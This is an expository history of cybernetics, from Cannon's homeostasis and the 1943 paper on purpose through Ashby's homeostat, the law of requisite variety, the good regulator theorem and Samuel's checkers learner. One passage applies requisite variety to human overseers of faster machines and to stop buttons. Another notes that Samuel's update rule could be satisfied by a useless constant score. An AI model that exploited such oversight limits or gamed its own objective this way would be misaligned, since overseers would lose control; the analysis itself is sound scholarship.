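While engineers at Bell were learning why some amplifiers oscillate, the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon was studying how the body keeps variables such as temperature within narrow limits. He set out the idea in 1929 under the name homeostasis, and his popular book on it, *The Wisdom of the Body*, followed in 1932. The body holds blood pressure steady by changing the heart rate and the width of the blood vessels, and blood oxygen by changing the rate of breathing. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains that Cannon attributed this regulation to the autonomic nervous system, which acts without conscious effort.

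Temperature regulation is the bodily loop most like the heating of a house. Nerve endings in the skin and inside the body act as the sensors. When the body is too cold, blood vessels in the skin narrow so less heat reaches the surface, and the muscles shiver. When it is too hot, the vessels widen and the skin sweats.

Some rough figures show how such a loop behaves. A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat, and a 70-kilogram body needs about 245 kilojoules to warm by one degree. Suppose cold air raises the heat loss to 200 watts. Without correction, the body would cool by about 1.5°C in the first hour. Suppose also that shivering and narrower blood vessels together offset 200 watts of heat loss for each degree below 37°C. They offset the extra 100 watts once the body has cooled by half a degree, so its temperature settles at 36.5°C. Like one of Maxwell's moderators, this simplified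 loop leaves a lasting error, and a response twice as strong would halve it. The response also has a maximum, so if the cold takes more heat than shivering can replace, the temperature keeps falling.

The set point of such a loop can move. At the start of a fever, people shiver at a normal temperature because the body is regulating towards a higher one. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts credited Cannon with noticing that demands on a living system could alter the value it seeks. Their paper *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* summed up a conference on "teleological mechanisms". Teleology is explanation by ends or purposes.

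Cannon was cautious about the word "purpose". According to *The Things We Do*, the word does not appear in the index of *The Wisdom of the Body*, although he defended reasoning about purposes in physiology in a 1945 book. The claim that machines have purposes came from his colleague Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, and two people working on anti-aircraft fire.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

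Rosenblueth ran monthly dinners at Harvard Medical School, where a speaker read a paper on scientific method and the others criticized it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), regularly attended. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalled that the two had long wanted to work together on questions that fell between established sciences. They found a subject for that work because of the war.

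Aircraft had become too fast for the old methods of aiming. A plane flying at 100 metres a second travels a kilometre in the ten seconds a shell takes to reach it, so gunners had to aim at where the plane would be. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to build a device that would predict this position from the plane's recent track.

The simplest forecast extends a plane's track in a straight line, but pilots turn once the first shell bursts. A sideways acceleration half as strong as gravity, kept up for ten seconds, moves a plane about 250 metres off that line. Wiener expected these turns to be partly predictable. A turn that is too sharp makes the pilot black out or breaks up the plane. The controls act slowly, because they change the plane's acceleration first, then its velocity and then its position. A pilot under fire is also likely to fall back on trained habits.

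The predictor was to use statistics to exploit these regularities. In the simplest case, let *x* be the plane's present deviation from its average course, and let ρ be the correlation between that deviation and the one when the shell arrives. If the statistics stay the same over time, the forecast proportional to *x* with the smallest average squared error is ρ*x*. Its average squared error is 1 − ρ² times the average squared deviation, which is 19% at ρ = 0.9 and 75% at ρ = 0.5. The correlation usually weakens as the shell's flight gets longer. Wiener's method applied the same principle to the whole recorded track. Before the project with Bigelow began, Wiener, working with his colleague Samuel Caldwell, had tested his first ideas for the method on the differential analyser, a mechanical computer that Vannevar Bush had built at MIT.

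The historian Andrew Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project "was not a success". The method was not substantially better on recorded flights than a simpler predictor by Hendrik Bode, and the device never went into service.

Wiener and Bigelow needed a mathematical description of the gunner as well as the gun, because a human often tracked the target. They concluded that voluntary movement depends on feedback. Someone picking up a pencil decides to pick it up but does not choose which muscles to contract. The distance still to go shrinks at each stage, and the nervous system must continually receive information about how much remains, from the eyes or from the sense of where the limbs are.

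Two disorders seemed to fit the idea that feedback guides human movement. In tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis, damage to the spinal nerves destroys the sense of limb position, so patients cannot pick up a pencil unless they watch their hand, much as a feedback loop would fail without its sensor. Wiener and Bigelow then asked Rosenblueth whether any condition made patients overshoot and swing uncontrollably, as a ship's steering engine does when its feedback is too abrupt. He immediately named purpose tremor, which doctors often saw after injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement.

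### The 1943 paper

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned these observations into a general scheme. They defined behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings, without reference to what is inside the object. An input is any outside event that changes the object, and an output is any change the object makes in its surroundings. They contrasted this approach with a "functional" study, which examines an object's structure. A functional study finds deep differences between animals and machines, because animals consist largely of proteins and machines largely of metal, but a study of behaviour can use the same categories for both.

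They then divided behaviour four times. Each row of the table divides only the class in the middle column of the row above.

| Basis of the division | Class divided further | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the energy | Active: the object supplies the energy for its output | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Direction towards a goal | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a clock, a roulette wheel |
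| Signals from the goal during the action | Feedback, or "teleological": an amoeba following a source | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Forecasting | Predictive: a cat running to where the mouse will be | Non-predictive: the amoeba, a bloodhound on a trail |

Predictive behaviour can be of different orders. A cat chasing a mouse predicts only the mouse's path, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Archery requires a higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that humans might differ from other mammals partly in the orders of prediction they can manage.

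The second division contains the paper's main claim about machines, that some are "intrinsically purposeful". The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move towards any particular final condition. A gun can help someone hit a target, but it can equally well fire at random. A torpedo that steers towards a ship differs from both because seeking the target is part of how it works. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that engineers already called such machines servomechanisms.

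The third division redefines teleology. Scientists distrusted the idea because it seemed to make a goal cause the action that came before it. Rosenblueth and colleagues restricted the word to behaviour controlled by the error, the difference between the object's present state and the final state that counts as its purpose. The error exists now, so the future does not have to act on the present, and teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism. A torpedo turns left because its target is now to the left, and it would turn even if it were going to miss.

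The paper is less clear about feedback. It allows for purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is over too quickly for the snake's eyes to correct it. Yet it also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in biology, suggests that the two statements use "feedback" differently, since a signal from the frog starts the strike but does not adjust it on the way. That reading fits the snake but not another of the paper's examples, a machine set to hit a luminous object although it cannot detect light, because the only signal from the object went to whoever aimed the machine.

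Feedback can also make a machine miss its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light. If it overshoots badly when the light moves, it receives a stronger signal to turn back and overshoots further on the other side. The swings grow until the machine misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues explained that poorly damped feedback turns from negative to positive at certain frequencies, an effect that can be tested for with Nyquist's criterion.

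They compared this machine with a patient whose cerebellum is damaged. The patient shows no obvious tremor at rest, but when asked to lift a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. From this likeness they proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison gave physiologists a hypothesis to test, but the cause cannot be identified from the growing swings alone, because too much gain, too long a delay and too little damping can all produce them, and so could damage in more than one part of the loop.

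### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the scheme in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He observed that the definition of behaviour is so wide that a static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also complained that the definition of a goal rests on the word "correlation", which the 1943 paper never explains. One of his examples of the word's ordinary meaning was the correlation between the hands of a clock, which the 1943 paper had used as its example of a machine without a purpose.

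The first point is correct but is a weak objection, because Rosenblueth and colleagues had themselves called the bare notion of behaviour too broad to be useful and had introduced their divisions for that reason. The second is a stronger objection. The hands of an ordinary clock have no final condition, but an alarm clock set for seven reaches one when it rings, and ringing at seven is a definite correlation in time with another event. Strictly by the definition, then, the alarm clock has a goal, unless we add that the goal belongs to the sleeper.

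Taylor generalized this difficulty, arguing that nobody can identify the goal of a lifeless machine without implicitly relying on human purposes. Every process has some final condition. A torpedo's run ends with a hit, a loud noise and a wrecked torpedo, and knowing that it ends this way is not enough to determine which of these the torpedo was seeking.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road, plainly in order to run him down. They then asked whether the analysis of the car's behaviour would differ in any important way if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. The man's best way to escape is the same in both cases. If the car swerves after him when he dodges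 left, and again when he dodges right, he has good evidence that it is chasing him, whether or not a person is driving.

The example also partly answers Taylor about final conditions. A single run of the torpedo fits many possible goals, but repeated trials can distinguish between them. If the torpedo follows the target when it moves, and moving other objects makes no difference, then the torpedo is steering by the target. An observer can learn this without opening the casing. Such trials cannot show whether anything in the car wants the man dead, but the reply treated that as unnecessary for a scientific use of "purpose".

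Rosenblueth and Wiener also conceded that purposeful behaviour could be passive, which widened their class to include a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. Both come to rest in a preferred position, but so does a marble in a bowl. If every object that returns to a resting point has a purpose, the word no longer separates the torpedo from most of the physical world. The original requirement that the object supply its own energy was more useful because it distinguishes a marble, which can only roll downhill, from a heating system, which can burn fuel for as long as the cold lasts.

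Taylor held that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some result and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about. He included unspoken beliefs, such as a man's belief that the chair he sits on will hold him. This account fits people well, but it excludes the torpedo and does not explain how an observer could tell whether an amoeba or a frog has beliefs.

### Goals that are missing or never reached

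The 1943 definition applies with little difficulty to a machine whose goal exists but is never reached, because it requires only that the machine's behaviour be "directed to" a final condition. The light-seeker that swings past its lamp still receives light from it, and each turn still depends on the error.

An observer who infers a machine's goal from the state it ends up in can get the goal wrong. The thermostat beside the heater had a set point of 20°C but left the room at 16°C, so someone who watched only the room would conclude that the system's goal was 16°C. Warming the thermostat by hand, or moving it across the room, would show that the system controls the temperature at the sensor. The people in the house wanted the room itself to be at 20°C, but an observer would have to ask them to learn that, because no experiment on the heating could reveal it.

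The 1943 definition is harder to apply to goals that do not exist. Suppose a woman searches a drawer for keys that are in her car. Her behaviour is plainly purposeful, but the drawer contains nothing with which she could reach the correlation that the definition requires, and she receives none of the signals from the goal that its account of feedback requires.

Control engineering offers a repair. A thermostat set to 25°C in a house that can only reach 20°C is regulating towards a condition that does not exist. It can do this because it only needs to compare its reading with the setting on the dial, which does exist. In the same way, the woman carries a description of her keys, compares it with what she sees, and keeps searching while the two don't match. The description is far more complicated than a number on a dial, but each is inside the system that uses it, so the goal itself doesn't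 have to exist.

This repair gives up part of the original method, because the setting and the description belong to the internal organization that Rosenblueth and colleagues had deliberately left out. The objection therefore succeeds against a definition of purpose based only on outward behaviour, but it does not refute feedback as an explanation of how a machine pursues a target. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, similarly observed that, in the dispute as a whole, the critics had mainly attacked the "black box" assumptions and the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the idea of feedback more or less on intuition.

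### Jonas on serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas accepted that feedback explains how a torpedo finds its target, but in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953) he denied that this gives the torpedo a purpose. In his view, it serves the purpose of the people who built and fired it. The 1943 paper had made the same distinction for a clock, attributing the purpose to its owner, and Jonas argued that adding a sensor and a steering mechanism does not move the purpose from the owner into the machine.

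Jonas traced the difference between animals and machines to need. A servomechanism can imitate how an animal perceives food and moves towards it, but the animal also wants the food, because it has to keep replacing its own substance to go on existing. He argued that goals matter to a living thing because it will die if it stays idle for too long, whereas a machine can stand idle and still be the same machine.

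In a related argument, Nahas says that a knife's purpose comes from its maker or user, so it cannot explain what purpose is, and that an account of purpose modelled on artefacts leaves out the agent on whom they depend. Nahas also notes that the servomechanisms of the period did not reproduce the main point of Cannon's homeostasis, keeping the organism alive.

This is a strong objection to calling the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", at least if the phrase means more than that target-seeking is part of how it works. It does not show that only living things could have purposes of their own. A machine that had to find fuel and repair itself to keep running could in principle have needs, and Jonas would then have to say what else it lacked. In 1952 the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who built a self-adjusting machine called the homeostat, described an organism as a mechanism whose basic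 task is to keep itself alive. He compared its vital variables to the readings on a ship's dials, which must stay within certain limits. Nahas objects that the readings have nothing to do with the ship's continued existence, but that is not true of every dial, since a ship may well sink if its boiler pressure goes too high.

Jonas's distinction makes no difference to someone in the torpedo's path, because the torpedo's course depends on its sensor and steering. The distinction matters when the torpedo goes wrong. A torpedo that turns round and homes in on the submarine that fired it is still reducing its error, and has failed only by the standard of the crew, whose purpose was not part of the feedback loop.

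### The Macy conferences and the military origin

The ideas spread through ten meetings that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored and McCulloch chaired between 1946 and 1953. The meetings brought together mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists. According to Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who took part, later called the 1943 paper "the first great paper on cybernetics". Wiener named the new field in his book, taking the word from the Greek for a steersman.

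The participants in this movement hoped to extend the theory widely, but they sometimes stated it loosely. McCulloch and Pitts, for example, wrote that feedback regulates only while its gain is less than one, a rule that Black's amplifiers had already disproved. Their account of conflicts between loops was sounder. Swallowing and breathing in at the same time would kill an animal, so one circuit must be able to inhibit the other.

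McCulloch and Pitts also described rats that, at certain levels of deprivation, preferred food to sex, sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food. No single scale of value can represent these preferences, because food would have to score higher than itself. The two concluded that an animal's goals differ in kind and have no common measure. They still hoped that people could build a world society with enough negative feedback to prevent another war, but said that researchers would need years of data to find out whether feedback explains the stability of groups at all.

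Historians disagree about how much the field owed to the war. Peter Galison counts cybernetics among the "Manichean sciences", along with game theory and operations research, because all of them grew out of the effort to predict and defeat an intelligent enemy. Pickering also starts from the predictor, but considers the founding step to be the decision to apply feedback as widely as possible, to machines, animals and people. Nahas looks further back, to Harvard philosophers and psychologists who treated purpose as something visible in behaviour. Wiener attended courses taught by two of them, Ralph Barton Perry and Edwin Holt, between 1911 and 1913. In 1917 Perry published a very similar account of purpose, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among its examples. Nahas admits that the evidence of direct influence is limited and circumstantial, but Perry's paper shows that the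 idea did not depend on anti-aircraft guns. The wartime work added the mathematics of prediction and a practical reason to describe a pilot, a gunner and a gun in the same terms.

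## 1948–1970: Ashby's homeostat and the theory of regulators

An automatic pilot keeps a plane level only if it is connected the right way round to the ailerons, the flaps that roll the plane. If the connection is reversed, every correction adds to the roll until the plane turns over. Ross Ashby, the psychiatrist who compared an animal's vital variables to the dials of a ship, wanted a machine that could recover from a mistake like this without help.

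### The homeostat

Ashby completed the homeostat in 1948. It had four identical units, each with a magnet that swung from side to side on a pivot. Each unit produced an electric current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre. The current ran through coils beside the other three magnets and pushed them. For each connection, one control set the direction of the push and another set its strength.

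With some settings, the magnets came to rest at the centre and returned there when someone displaced them, but with others a small push started a runaway. Ashby could choose the settings by hand or leave them to a stepping switch in each unit. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four switches gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. He had wired the positions with values from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet moved more than about 45° from the centre, its switch moved on one position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back.

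In one demonstration, Ashby joined three units in a ring. Units 1 and 2 each pushed the next unit in the same direction as their own movement, but unit 3 pushed unit 1 the opposite way. When he pressed magnet 1 down, magnets 2 and 3 followed, and magnet 3 then forced magnet 1 back up. This is negative feedback, and the ring was stable.

Ashby then reversed the connection from unit 2 to unit 3. The ring now contained two reversals, which cancel out, so any movement of magnet 1 came back to it as a push in the same direction. The magnets ran away from the centre past their limits, and the switch controlling the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 began to step. It stopped at a setting that reversed this connection too. With three reversals the feedback was negative again, and the magnets settled at the centre. When Ashby pressed magnet 1 down again, magnet 2 moved up.

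Ashby also tested the machine with changes he had not thought of when he built it. He joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, which made the system unstable. The switches stepped until they reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre.

### Two loops

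Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. Its inner loop corrects ordinary disturbances, as a thermostat does. Its outer loop monitors certain essential variables and changes the inner loop's wiring whenever one of them leaves its limits. The changes stop at the first arrangement that lets the inner loop keep the variables within their limits by itself.

The homeostat's outer loop used much less information than reinforcement learning does. It registered only whether a magnet had crossed its limit, and the next setting was no more likely to work than the last. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents with an outer loop that can also revise the limits, which Ashby's loop left fixed.

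Ashby thought that animals learn in much the same way. A rat on an electrified grid runs, squeals and bites until it happens to press the pedal that stops the shocks, and after about ten trials it usually goes straight to the pedal. Ashby trained the homeostat in a similar way. Whenever magnet 2 moved the same way as magnet 1, he forced magnet 3 beyond its limit, which made the switches step. The machine made the forbidden movement twice, then made the opposite one and kept doing so. Ashby noted that the trainer in such an experiment is part of the feedback loop.

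The method fails if the limits are in the wrong place or on the wrong variable. Animals spit out strychnine because it tastes bitter, but they swallow a tasteless poison, since nothing they can sense leaves its normal range. Ashby also cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. She had broken an arm at the age of one without complaint, and her mother had smelled burning several times and found her leaning against the stove. The method also fails when harm comes without warning, because trial and error works only if the system survives its errors. If one position of the magnets had released a spring that wrecked the machine, the homeostat would have done nothing to avoid that position.

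William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built machines with the opposite strengths at about the same time. He compared the homeostat to a cat by the fire, which stirs only when something disturbs it. His own "tortoises" were small three-wheeled robots, each with two vacuum tubes, a light sensor and a contact that closed when the shell hit something. A tortoise moved towards a moderate light, turned away from a very bright one and worked its way round obstacles. When its battery ran low, bright light no longer repelled it, so it could enter a lit hutch and recharge. This brought it closer than a torpedo to having the kind of needs that Hans Jonas thought machines lacked. But its wiring never changed, so it could not have corrected its steering if someone had reversed it.

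### How long adaptation takes

The homeostat could find a stable setting quickly because it had only four units. Suppose instead that a machine has a hundred parts and that its outer loop can detect success only when all of them are right at once. Each trial resets every part at random, with an equal chance of being right or wrong. The chance of success on each trial is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the machine needs about 10³⁰ trials on average, which would take about 4 × 10²² years at one trial a second.

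If a machine with 100 parts can get one part right, leave it alone and go on to the next, each part takes two trials on average. The whole job then takes about 200 trials, or a little over three minutes at one trial a second. If all the parts can adjust at the same time, each stopping when it is right, about eight rounds are enough. Ashby made the comparison for a thousand parts, where the number of trials needed to get every part right in the same trial has over 300 digits.

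The saving depends on detecting when one part is right while others are still wrong, and on keeping it right during later changes. The homeostat usually did neither. When it adapted to a second environment, it generally lost its adaptation to the first. Ashby concluded that a brain cannot work like a giant homeostat and must contain partly independent subsystems. Learner drivers lack this independence, and the car swerves whenever they change gear. But the subsystems cannot be completely separate, because steering and braking sometimes have to act together.

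### The law of requisite variety

In the 1950s Ashby turned from how a regulator arrives at its wiring to what any regulator can achieve. He described regulation as a game in which a disturbance comes first, the regulator selects a response to it, and a table gives the outcome for that pair. The goal is to keep the number of different outcomes small.

The table below has eight disturbances and two responses.

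| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome after response A | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Outcome after response B | b | a | d | c | f | e | h | g |

A regulator that always gives response A allows all eight outcomes. If it answers odd-numbered disturbances with A and even-numbered ones with B, only a, c, e and g occur. No strategy can do better, because each response gives a different outcome for each disturbance. With two responses, at most two disturbances can therefore lead to the same outcome, so eight disturbances produce at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes.

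In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* outcomes, on the condition that different disturbances always have different outcomes when the response stays the same. Ashby called the number of possibilities "variety" and usually measured it by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

In base-2 logarithms, the example has 3 bits of disturbance and 1 bit of response, leaving 2 bits, or four outcomes. This is the law of requisite variety. It follows from counting, so no new component or better circuit can avoid it.

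The condition matters because the surroundings often reduce the number of outcomes without any action by the regulator. A seal's blubber, for example, keeps its body temperature nearly constant across many water temperatures without any response from the seal. If each response gives the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *D*/(*kR*). With *k* = 2, the regulator in the example might reduce the outcomes to two.

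The law also limits regulation over time. Ashby set readers an exercise about a ship whose captain can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. These orders carry at most about 6.3 bits a second. If responding to gusts, shoals and traffic requires more than that, some of their effects will reach the ship however skilled the captain is.

An overseer who is slower or simpler than a machine has the same difficulty. Suppose a machine makes a hundred two-way choices in the time an inspector takes to make one. The choices can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and if each combination has a different result, the inspector's single decision can at best halve the number of results. Oversight can still work if the overseer doesn't need to control every detail. For example, an inspector who only has to keep a machine inside a fence can ignore most differences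 in its path.

A stop button avoids the limit because the law's condition doesn't hold for it. Pressing the button stops the machine whatever it was about to do, so one response can cancel any amount of variety. However, stopping the machine also ends its useful work, and the overseer must press the button before the damage happens.

An overseer can also delegate regulation to a second machine. Ashby showed that whoever sets the target of a perfect regulator controls the outcome completely, without having to respond to any disturbance. For example, someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C does not need to know when the wind changes. After delegating, the overseer has to know that the second machine measures the right thing.

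### The good regulator theorem

A thermostat cannot react to a cold draught until the room has started to cool. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that a regulator working only from errors can never be perfect, because it detects a disturbance only through its effect. They contrasted this with a cow in an icy wind. A centre in the cow's brain generates heat when its blood cools, but the skin detects the cold first, so the blood may even warm slightly before it cools. A regulator that responds to causes could in principle prevent every error. Conant and Ashby set out to prove that such a regulator must contain a model of whatever it regulates.

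Their proof concerns a system whose events *s* have fixed probabilities. The regulator answers each event with a response *r*, possibly choosing at random, and the pair determines an outcome *z*. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more varied. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator "produces events R which are related to the events S by a mapping". That is, for some function *h*, the regulator always responds to *s* with *r* = *h*(*s*).

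The proof starts with an optimal regulator that sometimes answers the same event *s* with *r*₁ and sometimes with *r*₂. Suppose these responses lead to different outcomes, *z*₁ and *z*₂. The regulator could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting slightly towards whichever response makes the probabilities of *z*₁ and *z*₂ more unequal. With only two outcomes, for example, a shift from 50% each to 60% and 40% lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.97 bits. But an optimal regulator already keeps this entropy as low as possible, so *r*₁ and *r*₂ must lead to the same outcome. Replacing the random choice with a fixed one for every *s* therefore leaves the outcomes unchanged and gives the function *h*.

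Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but called them needlessly complicated. They still concluded that designers of regulators now had to make models, and that a brain must model its environment to be successful and efficient.

### What the theorem leaves out

The conclusion depends on a very weak meaning of "model". Wentworth (2021) objected in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the theorem shows only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state. A device that copies its input would qualify, however complex the system, and so would one that always gives the same response, since a constant is also a function. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state, so the regulator never has to infer anything from partial evidence, which is the usual reason for building a model. *Thoughts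 on the Good Regulator Theorem* judges the result correct but trivial.

An outcome can also have low entropy and still be bad. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Cleaning works only some of the time, so the outcome varies, while doing nothing leaves the streets reliably filthy. By Conant and Ashby's measure, doing nothing is the better regulation. Another commenter replied that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular, which is how the 1970 paper defines it. That answers the charge of a mathematical mistake, but the theorem still doesn't guarantee the result people want. By the same measure, the thermostat beside the heater would be optimal because it holds the room at exactly 16°C every day.

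These objections don't invalidate the proof, but they show that it establishes much less than the original paper's title claims. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the original paper has over 1,700 citations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) draws inspiration from the spirit of the theorem but considers its premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

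Control engineers have a narrower, more precise result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, if a controller completely removes the effect of some class of disturbances, and still does so when the machine's properties change slightly, it must contain a mechanism that can generate disturbances of that class. The integral action in Maxwell's governors, which cancels a constant load, is a simple case. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that the corresponding theory for nonlinear systems needs further conditions, including smoothness and stability.

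### Repairs

Wentworth looked for conditions under which a regulator would have to store a model in the ordinary sense. In this version, the regulator first sees data *X*, but can keep only a summary *M* of it. It later receives *Y*, which determines the task, and must act using only *M* and *Y*.

Suppose *X* is an evening weather report. If the regulator only has to decide the next morning whether to take an umbrella, *M* can be a single yes or no. If it might have to bet on rain at any odds, *M* has to store the probability of rain.

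The general proof has the same structure. If two reports imply the same probabilities for the system's state, the same plan is best after either, so a summary of minimum size does not distinguish them. The summary must distinguish reports that imply different probabilities if the best action for some possible task differs between them. *M* therefore corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the system's states given *X*. This makes *M* a real model, but only for a regulator that acts optimally, stores as little as possible and may face a sufficiently wide range of tasks. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the weaker, single-stage result to partly random outcomes.

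Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a result that covers every good regulator, but the model in it is something an observer attributes to the regulator. The observer chooses which combined states of regulator and environment count as good. The regulator succeeds if some of these states form a set that the combined system never leaves once it is inside.

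Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25°C. The system stays within a set of states where the heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 22°C, and off only when it is between 21 and 25°C. An observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22°C. Because the system never leaves this set, the belief attributed to the thermostat at the next step will also be true. Virgo and colleagues showed that successful regulation always comes with a consistent set of such beliefs, and vice versa.

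However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, that the door is somewhere in the good set. The theorem covers the doorstop as well as a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, so Virgo and colleagues rejected Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must always begin with a model.

A machine that can do many different things is another matter. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to *n* steps, with a probability of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules do not change. They proved that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can estimate the probability *P* that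 a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as making an action succeed at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. A competent agent tends to choose the likelier goal, so moving the dividing line and noting where the choice changes gives an estimate of *P*. If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101.

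The agent's behaviour must therefore contain the information, though not necessarily as a separate, identifiable component. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only the immediate effects of their next action, because Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on such goals reveals nothing definite about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

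Rare events are still not covered. If *P* is 0.01, the permitted error for goals of 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than *P*, so an agent can meet this standard of competence without having learned that such an event can happen.

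## 1950–1964: Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Ashby's homeostat searched for wiring that would keep its magnets within fixed limits. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that revised its own measure of good play as it played. Norbert Wiener used such programs as his main example in a warning about automation, and Samuel replied that the warning was mistaken.

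### How the checkers program learned

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, estimated that a complete analysis of the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. At three choices a nanosecond, that would take 10²¹ centuries. The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, usually at least three and further when captures were possible, and gave each position it reached a score. The score was a weighted sum:

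score = fixed weight × piece advantage + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Piece advantage compares the two sides' pieces, counting a king as one and a half ordinary men. Each *f* measures another feature of the board, such as how freely one side can move compared with the other, and each *w* is that feature's weight. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. The program scored the positions a few moves ahead, then worked backwards, assuming it would always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. This gave the current position a second score, which Samuel called "backed-up".

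The program learned by adjusting its direct score for a position to agree with the backed-up one. Suppose it scored the current position at 4, but the expected line of play led to a position worth 10. Looking ahead is usually more reliable than judging a position at sight, so the program treated 4 as too low, which meant that features that raised the score should get more weight and those that lowered it should get less. For each feature, the program kept a running record of how consistently its contribution had the same sign as the difference between the two scores, and set the weights from these records. If one feature's record was 0.6 and another's was 0.25, the ratio was 2.4. Samuel's rule dropped the fraction and raised 2 to the resulting power, so the first weight became 2², or four, times the second.

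In training, the program played both sides, as Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After Alpha lost several games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel did this to free Alpha from weights that small changes could no longer improve.

At first the weights oscillated because the program saved a position's score, changed the weights, and then compared the saved score with a backed-up score from the new weights. Samuel likened this to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop. The room heater that worked from a minute-old reading had the same fault. Samuel fixed the program by having it rescore the old position with the new weights before comparing the two scores.

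In the first seven games of one series, the most heavily weighted feature changed at least 14 times and the program played extremely badly. By the end of the 28-game series, opponents called it a better-than-average player. Samuel reported that the program could learn to beat the person who wrote it in 8 to 10 hours of machine play.

### Agreement without skill

A program that gave every position the same score would pass this test perfectly. If every position is worth 7, looking ahead always leads to a position worth 7, so the two scores agree and the program has nothing to correct. The scores are also useless for choosing a move. Samuel admitted this in a footnote, with the example of a program that scores a position by counting the squares on the board.

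Samuel's safeguard was the fixed weight on piece advantage. Suppose a piece is worth 10 points and the sides are level, but the program can force a capture. Counting only pieces, the direct score is 0 and the backed-up score is 10. The program can't narrow this gap by adding a constant to both scores, but it can by giving weight to features that tend to come before captures. The sign of the fixed weight also defined the task. Samuel noted that with the sign reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces.

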